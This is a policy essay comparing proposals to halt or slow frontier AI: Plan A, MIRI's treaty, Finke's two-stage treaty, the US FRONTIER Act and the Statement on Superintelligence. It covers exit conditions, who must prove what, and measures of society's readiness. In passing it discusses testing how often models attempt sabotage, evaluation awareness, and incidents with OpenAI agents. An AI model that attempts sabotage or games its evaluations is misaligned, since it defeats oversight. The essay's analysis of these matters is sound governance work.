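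The United States and China make the main decisions together, and other countries follow the rules in return for a share of the benefits. National regulators can work out the details without a single global regulator because companies must publish their algorithms and training code, though not their models' weights. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that transparency could let people learn what's scary and stop doing it.

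The same openness helps secret projects. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, estimates that it would leak about 38% of progress to them in usable form, compared with 7% under strict secrecy. But the wider world would get about 90% of the information that matters for safety decisions, compared with almost none under strict secrecy. Many independent experts could then check a safety case, which partly answers Westover's worry about auditors who give way to pressure, though openness does not help if nobody knows what a good safety case looks like.

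### Why the plan runs to about 2040

The date is a compromise between going too fast and waiting too long. Astral Codex Ten gives three main reasons not to go slower. The agreement could fall apart, as the nuclear deal with Iran did within a few years. A government might also hide about 1.5% of its own AI chips, and the AI Futures Project thinks it would need more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage. Chips and algorithms would keep improving until people could train a dangerous system on equipment too small for inspectors to find. A pandemic or nuclear war could also happen while people wait for AI that could help prevent one.

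None of these reasons shows that alignment will be ready by 2040. Astral Codex Ten says the scenario moves quickly to superintelligence partly for the sake of the story. Once trustworthy AI systems protect the world against war and broken agreements, waiting becomes much less dangerous, and people should wait until 2100 if the systems advise it. Only the alignment of expert-level AI has to be finished while the agreement lasts, and the alignment of superintelligence can take longer.

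*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* reports a co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously weakening in its first ten years. If the yearly risk stayed constant, an agreement would have about a one-in-eight chance of remaining intact after 30 years. The AI Futures Project cites this risk as an argument against a long halt, but by the same estimate, an agreement has no better than an even chance of remaining intact through the project's own ten-year schedule.

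Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt Plan A, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The authors put the chance of something like the plan happening at 5% to 20%.

### A slowdown with no single exit

Under another proposal from 2026, governments would slow AI instead of halting it or setting a fixed ceiling. About as much progress as the world saw in 2025 would take 5 to 10 years. The slowdown would begin as soon as possible and last until someone built superintelligence, so nobody would have to choose when to halt development or when to resume it.

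It matters whether governments slow everything by the same factor or set a fixed rate. Suppose four jumps in capability, each as large as the progress of 2025, separate current AI from a dangerous system, and AI's help with research makes each jump take half as long as the one before.

| Jump | No slowdown | Everything five times slower | Fixed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 5 years | 5 years |
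| Second | 6 months | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| Third | 3 months | 15 months | 5 years |
| Fourth | 6 weeks | 7.5 months | 5 years |
| Total | About 2 years | About 9 years | 20 years |

The AI Futures Project criticizes rules that limit capability research to a constant share of computing power. Such rules slow progress by a constant factor, so more than half the time goes to the first and safest jump in capability. Extra time is most valuable late, when the danger is greatest and AI can help most with safety. Holding capability growth to a fixed rate avoids much of this problem, but governments would need a reliable measure of capability to enforce it. Perplexity alone would not be enough, for the reasons Kaplan gives.

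AI 2040 also reverses the burden of proof in MIRI's treaty, because capability keeps rising unless someone shows that it should stop. Governments would still have to decide at every level whether to move to the next, but doing nothing would count as a decision to continue. One remedy is to stop after each jump until scientists broadly agree that they understand the most capable existing systems. That would be safer, but each stop would again need a rule for when to end it.

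### What researchers would learn while waiting

A halt gives researchers more time to study the same models, while a gradual rise gives them models closer to the ones they worry about. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that the amount of relevant safety work matters more than the number of years. If the world had held AI back before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, researchers might have had to discard most of what they learned. The article therefore argues that a well-run five-year slowdown is better than a ten-year pause at a low level of capability.

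More capable systems would also do some of the alignment research. According to the article, this research might take hundreds or thousands of years at human speed, but many fast AI researchers could finish it sooner. Astral Codex Ten describes a scenario with tens of billions of researcher-years. That figure greatly overstates the benefit unless people can check the results or trust the systems that produced them.

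Under MIRI's halt, researchers could still use existing models as assistants, plant faults in them and develop better tools for inspecting them. The treaty also lets its technical body approve exceptions for safety evaluations, even above the training limit. Whether this is enough depends partly on how broad the exceptions are, since many alignment experiments use training methods that the research ban might cover.

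*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a 95% chance of a great future if governments carry out Plan A well for ten years. It gives 50% for a ten-year slowdown that uses only strict limits on computing power, with no exceptions for safety research, and 20% for no slowdown. These are one person's guesses, but they reflect a view that much depends on using the time properly. A badly run pause could even do harm by using up political support and a country's lead.

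### Overhang under each plan

Plan A's most serious drawback may be its overhang, the added chips that would be available for a race if the agreement collapsed. The two governments try to hold back advances in algorithms, which leak easily, and raise capability mainly by adding chips, which inspectors can count and guard. The extra computing power also lets developers use less efficient methods that keep a model's reasoning readable.

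Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates the effect. In the scenario, computing power grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project assumes that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast:

speed-up = 5^(log₁₀ of the growth in computing power)

After a 100-fold increase, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year takes about two weeks. After a 10,000-fold increase, it takes about 14 hours, which would leave little time to notice and correct a mistake. How much risk the extra speed adds depends on the danger without a plan. It adds little if takeover was already almost certain, but if a shortage of chips would have prevented an intelligence explosion, Plan A could cause one.

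The plan's safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction". America builds its new data centres in Mongolia, near China, and China builds its own in Canada. If the agreement fails, each country destroys its own chips before its rival can seize them, and both go back to a smaller agreed stock. The chips also stop working if the other country stops sending permission.

Forethought doubts that governments would go through with destroying a rival's data centres. Fear of retaliation discourages nuclear attacks, but here it could also discourage the strikes that the plan relies on. Governments might also have to destroy chip factories and much of an economy that had come to depend on robots, and hesitating for even a few days could be too long.

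MIRI's treaty would leave a smaller overhang of algorithms because it stops most of the research. But it does not remove existing chips, and it lets manufacturers make more under supervision. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country with chips could break out quickly, whereas one that had to rebuild the whole supply chain might need a decade or more. After a long halt, governments would have to raise the training limit in small steps even if all four exit conditions were met, because developers could otherwise use many years' worth of new chips at once.

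Forethought leans towards freezing the number of chips and raising capability slowly through better algorithms. The algorithms might leak, and the systems' reasoning might become harder to read. But if this approach went badly, governments could add chips later, whereas they would find it very hard to give up chips they had already built.

### If alignment is easier or harder than expected

If alignment is easy, MIRI's halt probably lasts too long. Leaders could shorten it, but they would first need years of results, a consensus and both governments' approval. Researchers also might not discover that alignment is easy, because they could not test their methods on stronger systems. Plan A would produce evidence from such tests sooner, and people would have the benefits of expert-level AI while they waited for more.

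If alignment turns out to be very hard, the halt has the better default, since prolonging it only requires continued enforcement. Plan A could get stuck at its most fragile point, with an enormous stock of chips and expert-level systems that people could contain but not trust. Waiting until 2100 would not yet be safe, because protection against war and broken agreements depends on first aligning those systems. A steady slowdown would be even worse, because it would reach the dangerous level on schedule unless someone stopped it.

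*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* suggests that, if safe development proved impossible, better evidence of misalignment could help the world move to a more stable halt. Governments might indeed agree more readily after seeing strong systems misbehave under control. But by then they would be asking people to give up further growth in a technology that most of the economy depended on.

The AI Futures Project considers the choice between a halt and a gradual rise close. In the passages quoted by *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, it prefers a halt if the international agreement is likely to last and more capable AI would add little to safety or too much danger. It prefers a gradual rise if the agreement is fragile and more capable AI can safely help. It also thinks the best kind of halt would stop frontier development for several years while the world plans a safe way to resume.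 Governments could begin with such a halt and switch to a gradual rise later, but the years they spent deciding would use up some of the time the agreement lasts.

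## A two-stage treaty: who certifies the end of a hold and who must prove what

MIRI's draft and AI 2040 both make the end of a hold depend on a test that nobody has written yet. Finke suggests signing a treaty anyway and using its first years to write the test.

The treaty would limit the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO sign it and that a few weaker countries stay outside. No signatory can switch off another's data centres, so governments comply mainly to protect their reputations. Better algorithms and data would still make models more capable under the limit, so the treaty is closer to pacing than to a full capability hold, but it raises the same problem of how to end it. Signatories would relax the treaty by raising the limit in steps, and a high enough limit would in effect end it.

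### Four tests and seven kinds of condition

Finke judges possible exit conditions by four tests:

- **Accuracy:** the condition tracks the real danger, even when companies work hard to satisfy its wording and opponents of AI work hard to keep it unmet.
- **Verifiability:** all signatories can tell whether the condition has been met.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** a government that changes its mind about AI still has a plausible way out.
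- **Precedent:** a similar condition has worked in an earlier treaty.

Accuracy and verifiability often conflict. For example, anyone can check whether a date has passed, but that doesn't show whether ending the hold is safe. Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, when that fear led them to accept international inspections. It also assumes that they expect large economic gains from AI, so an inaccurate condition that kept the limit in place too long would cost them a lot. Less frightened governments would care more about keeping their freedom to leave the treaty.

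Finke scores seven kinds of condition against these tests:

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the treaty has no planned end | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal by one state after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
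| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in preparedness, meaning safety research and society's defences | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a new body writes later | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |

Some of these scores are generous. Finke gives the absence of incidents a high score for verifiability, but months can pass before anyone outside a company hears of one, as happened with OpenAI's agents in Australia. Its accuracy is also doubtful because, as Finke acknowledges, a period without incidents with today's models is weak evidence about stronger ones. Someone who wanted the limit to stay could also cause an incident on purpose. A low threshold for incidents would be hard to set, because one database counted 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors.

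A global project has a different weakness. If the treaty requires a particular country to take part, that country can keep the limit in place by staying out.

Progress in preparedness is the only condition with a high score for accuracy, the test Finke considers most important. But nobody can yet specify how much progress is enough. Past treaties offer little help. Finke surveyed nine agreements on arms control and the environment, including the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement, and found none with criteria for deciding that it had achieved its purpose and could end. They mostly set out how a country may leave early.

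### Five years to write the exit conditions

Finke therefore recommends the last option in the table. The limit would apply from the start, and for five years a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The organisation would propose the conditions, and the signatories would decide whether to accept them. If the signatories had not agreed after five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

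The model for the two-stage treaty is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. Its signatories did not know enough to agree on limits, so they committed to research, and the Montreal Protocol set binding limits two years later. Finke would set the limits first and the exit conditions later, because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer did. This order would also let the AI treaty's signatories see how safety research fares under the limits before deciding how to end them.

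This design might get governments to sign because they could leave the hardest question until later, but it does not make that question any easier. The organisation would face the same gaps in the evidence that METR found in Anthropic's risk report, and its five years could end in a proposal that half the signatories reject. Finke would like researchers to start now by surveying American and Chinese experts on which risks matter and which methods could address them. Finke expects the answers to contradict each other at first but to converge as the risks become clearer.

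### Why four months' notice

A signatory could also withdraw at four months' notice, citing extraordinary events. Finke based this period on the situation most likely to make a government leave, in which a country outside the treaty, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. The signatories would need to be free to train larger models by the time the data centre is ready. The fastest current plan for a gigawatt-scale data centre allows 12 months, but one company has finished a frontier facility in about four. Even if the new data centre were built that quickly, a signatory that gave notice when construction began would be free at about the time it was finished.

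The signatory loses a week for every week it takes to notice the building site. After a short delay, the signatory would probably keep its lead, because it would have more chips and the newcomer would still have to train a model. Four months could be too long if builders get faster, but governments could accept a longer period if inspectors can track chips before construction starts. Four months is fairly short for a treaty. In a study of 86 international agreements that Finke cites, about seven in ten had longer notice periods.

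The clause also means nobody can count on the treaty lasting more than four months. If either the United States or China withdrew, the other would have little reason to stay. Each government would judge for itself whether events were extraordinary enough to justify withdrawal. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing threats from terrorists and rogue states, although its only treaty partner was Russia. Many countries still do not recognise North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but North Korea has not returned. Finke would drop the clause if no country outside the treaty had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

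### When the evidence is unclear

Under Finke's treaty, the limit lapses if the parties cannot agree, so a government that wants to resume can end it by rejecting the proposed conditions and then refusing an extension. Finke suggests that approval by a chosen group of signatories could be enough for the next phase, which would stop a single country from blocking it. Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, the halt continues until both leading governments agree to change it.

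The default matters when test results are inconclusive. Suppose a treaty lets the limit rise once the best existing model attempts sabotage in fewer than 1% of realistic tests. Evaluators run 200 independent tests and see two attempts, a rate of 1%. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be from about 0.1% to 3.6%.

| Who must prove their case | What they must show | Why they fail | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
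| Developers who want to resume | The rate is below 1% | It could be 3.6% | The hold continues |
| Governments that want to continue the hold | The rate is above 1% | It could be 0.1% | The hold ends |

More tests might settle the matter. If evaluators ran 2,000 tests and saw ten attempts, the upper bound would fall to about 0.9%, and the developers would have made their case. But if the true rate were 0.9%, the developers would need roughly 35,000 tests to do so, before allowing for evaluation awareness. A judge who has to weigh several kinds of evidence will seldom have even a confidence interval to rely on.

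The default also affects how much evidence people produce. If the hold lapses when the evidence is unclear, a developer gains by testing slowly and sharing little. If the hold continues, developers have a strong reason to pay for tests and open their records, but people who oppose AI for other reasons can keep demanding more evidence. Developers control the models and most of the records, so requiring them to make the case for ending the hold will probably produce better evidence. The parties could also agree in advance on a compromise for unclear results, such as allowing a much smaller increase than the developers requested.

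### Against presuming that work will resume

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute wants developers to bear the burden of proof. He argued this in a 2023 reply to *RSPs are pauses done right* (evhub, 2023), a post by an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's responsible scaling policy. Aguirre objected to the assumption that a company that pauses under such a policy will eventually have the right safeguards. He said developers may reach a point where nobody knows how to make the next generation safe, and that making it safe may not even be possible. He argued that a pause should not be presumed temporary, and that companies should have to show outside bodies that further scaling is safe before they continue.

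Aguirre also argued that if a company can end a pause once it believes its systems are safe, it faces the same competitive pressure as before to avoid pausing or to resume quickly. OpenAI's later complaint about the drawbacks of pausing and Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause support his argument.

His argument is less helpful on what developers would have to show. Who must prove a claim is separate from how strong the proof must be, so a regulator could put the burden on developers and still accept good evidence that falls short of certainty. If a rule has no presumption in favour of resuming and demands proof without defining it, it can become a presumption against resuming. Carlsmith's warning then applies, because governments are less likely to adopt a hold they see no way to end.

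### Who must prove what in US proposals

The main American proposals of 2026 put most of the burden of proof on the government. They would let developers continue unless officials act, although some would require developers to submit to outside testing.

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft. Under its proposal, qualified outsiders would have to test each model for its risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block deployment if it found the risks unacceptable. The comparison suggests a heavier burden on developers than the proposal would impose. An aircraft maker has to satisfy the regulator before its aircraft can carry passengers, whereas an AI company could release a tested model unless the government stepped in.

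A bipartisan bill introduced in July in the U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), goes further, because it also covers development and a company's internal use of a model. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend any of these after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the main steps:

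- The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, and it expires after 45 days.
- A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding.
- Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the risk has passed.
- At a hearing, the Secretary has to justify the order.

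To keep one model on hold for a year, the Secretary would need to make at least four findings in a row. Even if each had a 90% chance of being made, the order would have only about a 66% chance of lasting the year. A hold as long as Finke's five years would need 20 findings and would have about a 12% chance of lasting that long. The bill is therefore suited to stopping a particular dangerous model for a few months. It would be difficult to use against a training run that has not started, because the Secretary would have to show that a model nobody has built poses a present or impending danger.

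Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary has to show only that "adequate evidence" supports the order, and can appoint the officer who runs the hearing. A court can overturn a final order only on limited grounds, such as that it is arbitrary or unlawful. An order normally also covers later models that a company trains largely on the suspended model's output, which closes one way around a suspension.

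Anthropic's own draft bill, leaked in October, would make the government's task much harder. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that no other agency or official could suspend a model. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

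Senate negotiators want to give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care usually requires a company to take reasonable precautions, but it does not by itself require the company to prove a model is safe before building it. Semafor reported in September that the negotiators had not released their text, so outsiders could not tell who would have to prove what.

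Amodei again asked Congress for binding rules at the end of November. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

### Six possible judges

Whoever carries the burden of proof has to convince somebody. Every candidate for that role lacks some of the necessary knowledge or has a stake in the answer:

| Judge | What it knows | What it stands to gain | How it could fail |
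|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Most about the model and its training | Revenue and a better place in the race, if work resumes | It approves its own case, or resumes because a rival has |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Nearly as much as staff, if the company gives full access | Fees, continued access and future jobs | They soften findings to keep their access, or find a danger but cannot stop the work |
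| A national agency | What companies must report, and secret intelligence | Political credit and a national lead in AI | Politicians or companies influence it, or it has too few experts |
| An expert council | The science, but little about private models | Influence and research funding | Governments pick friendly members, or the members never agree |
| An international body | What governments let its inspectors see | A larger role for as long as the treaty lasts | A major power blocks it, or uses its staff to spy |
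| The public, by vote | How much risk people will accept, but few technical details | The benefits of AI, and protection from its dangers | Expensive campaigns or a recent scandal decide the result |

Embedded evaluators come closest to knowing what the developer knows, because they can watch a training run as it happens and ask staff about unpublished results. But access alone does not give them the authority to decide, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment show. An evaluator who can neither publish a finding nor stop a training run mainly supplies evidence for others to judge.

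The two American bills treat such evaluators differently. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to hire a government-licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, and government auditors would report each year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the company being evaluated could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, expects these evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price.

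Licensing reduces this problem, but the company would still choose its verifier under the House bill. The bill would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a disaster involving a model they had assessed. Verifiers could then report bad news without fear of being sued, but they would also escape much of the penalty for approving a dangerous model. A regulator could further weaken the company's influence by assigning evaluators itself and paying them from a levy on all developers.

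A national agency has the power that evaluators lack, which makes its independence more important. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get US approval before foreign nationals could use two of its models. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export control law. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticised the decision as poorly justified and the process as not transparent. An agency with this much discretion could keep a hold in place for a company the president dislikes and end it for a friendly one. Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft restricts officials so tightly because of the company's experience with the government.

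Amodei's June proposal calls for safeguards against political favouritism. The House bill requires written reasons, publication of final orders and reports to Congress, but it leaves the final decision to the Secretary, who must consult the department's new AI security official but can ignore the advice. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for doing little to set up the office that would write the rules and license the verifiers. An understaffed agency would have to rely on the companies' own analysis, even if nobody had tried to influence the agency.

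An expert council would be more independent of any one government, but its members need a question they can answer. Finke considers asking them to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the treaty. Presumably the treaty could end once the two estimates were close. But governments might not accept the answer, because they may worry more about unemployment than rogue AI, or be willing to take more risk than the council.

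Finke proposes instead to give the council a list of technical problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, and let it decide when researchers have solved them. This limits the council's power and makes its task clearer. But the governments would have to choose the right problems in advance, and solving them would not help if the real danger lay elsewhere.

An international body is the only judge in the table that rival states might both accept. Finke lets it propose conditions but not impose them, so it cannot break a deadlock. He limits its power because some governments will be more worried about AI than others, and conditions it set alone could be too lax for some and too strict for others. The body would also have a mild interest in making the conditions strict, since its importance depends on the limits it oversees.

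### Who restarts work under coordinated pausing

The choice of judge changes how a pause works, as an early design shows. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying it and similar models, and other developers would pause similar work. The pause would last while the first developer, perhaps with outside help, investigated the problem and added safeguards.

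The scheme has four versions, each with a different judge of when work can restart:

| Version | Who decides that work can restart |
|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing under public pressure | Each developer for itself |
| A contract among developers | The developers together |
| One auditor for all developers | The auditor |
| A legal duty to test and pause | A regulator, on the auditor's recommendation |

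Alaga and Schuett suggest using more demanding and more varied evaluations for restarting than for triggering the pause. This is sensible, because a developer that knows which test its model failed can train the model to pass that test without removing the danger. They do not say where to set the threshold for pausing or for restarting, and they expect the judge to need discretion.

They rank voluntary pausing last, although it is the easiest to introduce. Developers whose models had passed would want to restart before the one whose model had failed, and nobody could make them wait. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were close to this approach, since the company itself decided when to restart. A joint decision by all the developers would prevent early restarts but might break competition law, because rivals would be agreeing on when to hold back their products.

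Alaga and Schuett find the single auditor particularly promising. It would apply the same tests to everyone and could notify other developers without the companies dealing with each other directly. But developers may not want to give one organisation the power to cost them billions of dollars. Using several auditors would spread that power, but a company that had fallen behind could use its own auditor to trigger a pause and catch up. That company would also have a reason to argue against restarting. Whoever judges whether to restart therefore has to be wary of both sides, since rivals may exaggerate a danger and the developer may play it down.

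### Technical standards or a public vote

Some campaigners want a pause to end only when experts worldwide agree that AI is safe or the public gives a global mandate to resume. In the 2023 debate, a supporter of responsible scaling policies replied that such a mandate was practically unachievable and the wrong test, because the typical voter isn't qualified to judge whether more scaling is safe. The supporter preferred rigorous technical standards. The campaigner in the debate accepted much of this but expected the public to tolerate less risk than the experts would.

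Politics could also make a hold very hard to end. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026), antra, a contributor at the research group Anima Labs, argues that committees have done good work only on questions that were uncontroversial or out of the public eye. Ending an AI pause would be controversial and public. Antra thinks resuming would be virtually impossible, and that rational people would foresee this and defect from the pause. Antra also doubts that anyone could restrict the training of new AI systems for more than three or four years without some parties cheating. These are one person's guesses, and the record of existing treaties is mixed. Governments have left several of the agreements Finke surveyed, but none has left the Montreal Protocol.

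The case for technical standards is strongest on questions of fact that a popular vote would answer poorly, such as whether a model can escape from a data centre or how often it attempts sabotage. But once evaluators have estimated a 2% chance of catastrophe, further testing cannot settle whether that risk is acceptable. The answer depends on what people hope to gain from AI and how much danger they are willing to share, and AI experts have no special authority to decide that for them. A legislature could set the acceptable level of risk before a hold begins and leave a technical body to judge when developers have met it. Officials would then find it harder to adjust the level to suit a particular company, and voters would not have to assess a safety case.

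## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence: public consent and society's defences as conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would end only on two conditions: scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and it has "strong public buy-in". Under the second condition, the prohibition would stay in place if experts agreed that a superintelligent system was safe but the public did not want it.

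The Institute launched the Statement on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), and more than 71,000 people have signed it. The Institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), names signatories including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, five Nobel laureates, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, and political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. But they have very different worries, so they may find it harder to agree on when the prohibition should end.

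The Statement is narrower than a capability hold because developers could keep building stronger models until they reached superintelligence. That threshold is unclear because the Statement defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release says "most". Developers could reach the press release's threshold well before the Statement's.

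### Why alignment would not be enough

Russell presents the Statement as simply a demand for adequate safety measures, which fairly describes the first condition. Under the second, however, the public could reject a system that every expert considered safe. The first condition also covers more than alignment. Scientists would have to agree that development *will* be done safely, so a method that works in principle would not be enough if they expected companies to skip it. Bengio wants systems that cannot harm people, whether through misalignment or malicious use.

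Alignment leaves several dangers in place. An obedient system can help a terrorist build a weapon or help its owner seize power. Employers can also use it to replace workers faster than governments can respond. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists four catastrophic risks. Better alignment mainly reduces one of them, loss of control. The other three are misuse, war between great powers, and a lasting authoritarian regime.

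At least some protection against misuse and seizures of power has to come before superintelligence, even if an aligned system could solve the other problems itself. It might design vaccines or advise on new institutions, but somebody would have to decide what it worked on. If the system obeys whoever controls it, the first person to control it could use it to take over before anyone else benefited. If it refuses orders that conflict with its own values, its developers need to have chosen good values beforehand.

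### What readiness would look like

To measure society's defences against cyberattack, a regulator could track the share of important computer systems whose owners repair a newly found flaw before attackers can use it. If owners repair half of the remaining vulnerable machines every 30 days, one in eight of the originally vulnerable machines is still open to attack after 90 days, and an attacker with AI agents can search for all of them at once. The average repair time therefore matters less than the repair times of the slowest owners, such as hospitals and utilities with equipment they replace only every few years.

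OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations about its agents, which is discouraging because the company had not meant to attack anyone. But the notices cover only known incidents, and no one can calculate the defenders' success rate without knowing how many attempts failed.

To defend against a biological attack, society needs to detect the new disease, slow its spread with protective equipment and cleaner air, and then produce a vaccine. How long each step takes can be measured. The first COVID-19 vaccines came into use about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and governments and vaccine developers have since aimed for 100 days.

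Even a vaccine developed in 100 days could come too late without the other defences. If infections start with one person and double every five days, they reach about a million by day 100. If health officials detect the outbreak on day 30, at 64 infections, and protective measures then lengthen the doubling time to 20 days, the total by day 100 is only about 700. A readiness test should therefore cover detection and stocks of equipment as well as vaccines. Governments can build stockpiles in a few years if they pay for them, but improving the air in most public buildings would take much longer.

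Barnett and Scher doubt that defences can keep up with biological weapons, which appear much easier to make than to defend against. If they are right, a condition that required full protection would never be met. A more realistic condition would require partial protection along with strict controls on who can use the most capable models for biology.

A thief who copies a model's weights bypasses every safeguard on its official use. *We're not ready* warns that better tools or further training could later make a stolen model more dangerous, and that adequate information security could take years to build. Anthropic's pretraining delay would cover only a small part of that time.

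One useful measure compares how long it takes to copy a model with how long it takes to stop the copying. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which takes about 2 hours and 13 minutes to copy over a one-gigabit connection. OpenAI's September run continued for two and a half hours, long enough for a thief with that connection to copy the whole model. The company's new limit for carrying out an order to halt is 35 seconds, in which the thief could copy less than half a percent of it.

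A slower connection gives defenders more time. At 10 kilobits per second, the same copy would take 25 years, but the connection would carry only about 200 words a second. That is enough for a small research team but far too little for a product with millions of customers. A model is therefore much easier to secure during a hold than after release. A regulator could also pay skilled attackers to try to steal a dummy set of weights, and publish how much time and money the attackers had.

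A government could measure how many people who lose their jobs to AI have found new work or a sufficient income six months later. How fast jobs disappear matters as much as how many disappear. If a country can move 1% of its workers into new jobs each year, it can absorb the loss of 10% of jobs over ten years. If the same losses happen within two years, 8% of workers are still waiting for new jobs when those two years end, and the last of them will wait another eight years.

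Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, but this doesn't measure readiness for job losses. Finke suggests that an AI treaty could require each country to submit a plan for rapid job losses and other disruption before the limits rise. Governments can write plans in months, but they often miss deadlines. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, new national plans were due in February 2025, but only 57 of 194 parties had submitted one by September. Passing laws and paying for retraining would take longer than writing plans.

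Auditors could test for concentrated power by counting how many people would have to cooperate to secretly change a frontier model's instructions or turn it against the public. If one person could do it alone, the company is not ready. Auditors could also give the model unlawful orders that appear to come from the chief executive and see whether it obeys and whether anyone notices. These tests would take weeks, but laws on who may control such systems could take years, and courts would then have to enforce them against very rich companies or the government itself.

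Here too, the available figures measure worry. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a national survey that the Future of Life Institute released with the Statement, 65% of American adults considered the power that superhuman AI would give its creators a good reason not to develop it. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a harmful lock-in as medium even if the world halts frontier AI, but the other three risks as low. One plausible reason is that somebody could abuse the authority needed to enforce a halt.

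### How much a hold would help

A hold would do more for some of these conditions than for others:

| Condition | What a hold gives | What stronger AI could add | What takes years anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence | Attackers get no stronger models while owners make repairs | Discovery of flaws that current models miss | Replacing old equipment |
| Biological defence | Time to build defences before models can help attackers more | Faster vaccine design | Factories, stockpiles and cleaner indoor air |
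| Security of weights | No new, more valuable models to steal | Tougher tests by AI attackers | Secure buildings and hardware |
| Plans for lost work | Slower displacement of workers | More wealth to pay for support | Retraining, and changes to tax and benefits |
| Limits on power | No company pulls further ahead with a stronger model | Little, since it also makes control more valuable | Laws, and courts willing to enforce them |

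Biological defence may depend most on further AI progress, because a better model could speed up vaccine development and save lives in natural pandemics too. Specialised tools might supply much of that benefit without a more capable general model. The Statement's organisers favour such tools, and a hold on frontier capability could allow them. Securing model weights depends least on further AI progress, since engineers already know many ways to make theft harder.

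A hold does not stop existing models from replacing workers or finding flaws in software, and it does not make a legislature fund protective equipment. If a government makes biological defence an exit criterion but does not pay for it, the hold continues without making anyone much safer. Each condition therefore needs a budget and an organisation responsible for meeting it.

### What polls can measure

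Pollsters can survey a country within weeks, which makes public consent look like the easiest condition to measure, but the result depends heavily on the choices they offer. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) tested several versions of those choices on American voters in June, and Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) reports a second Bryson Gillette survey from September.

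| Poll | What people considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025, 2,000 adults | How companies should develop superhuman AI, if at all | 64% chose never or only once it is safe and controllable; 16% chose normal business processes or maximum speed |
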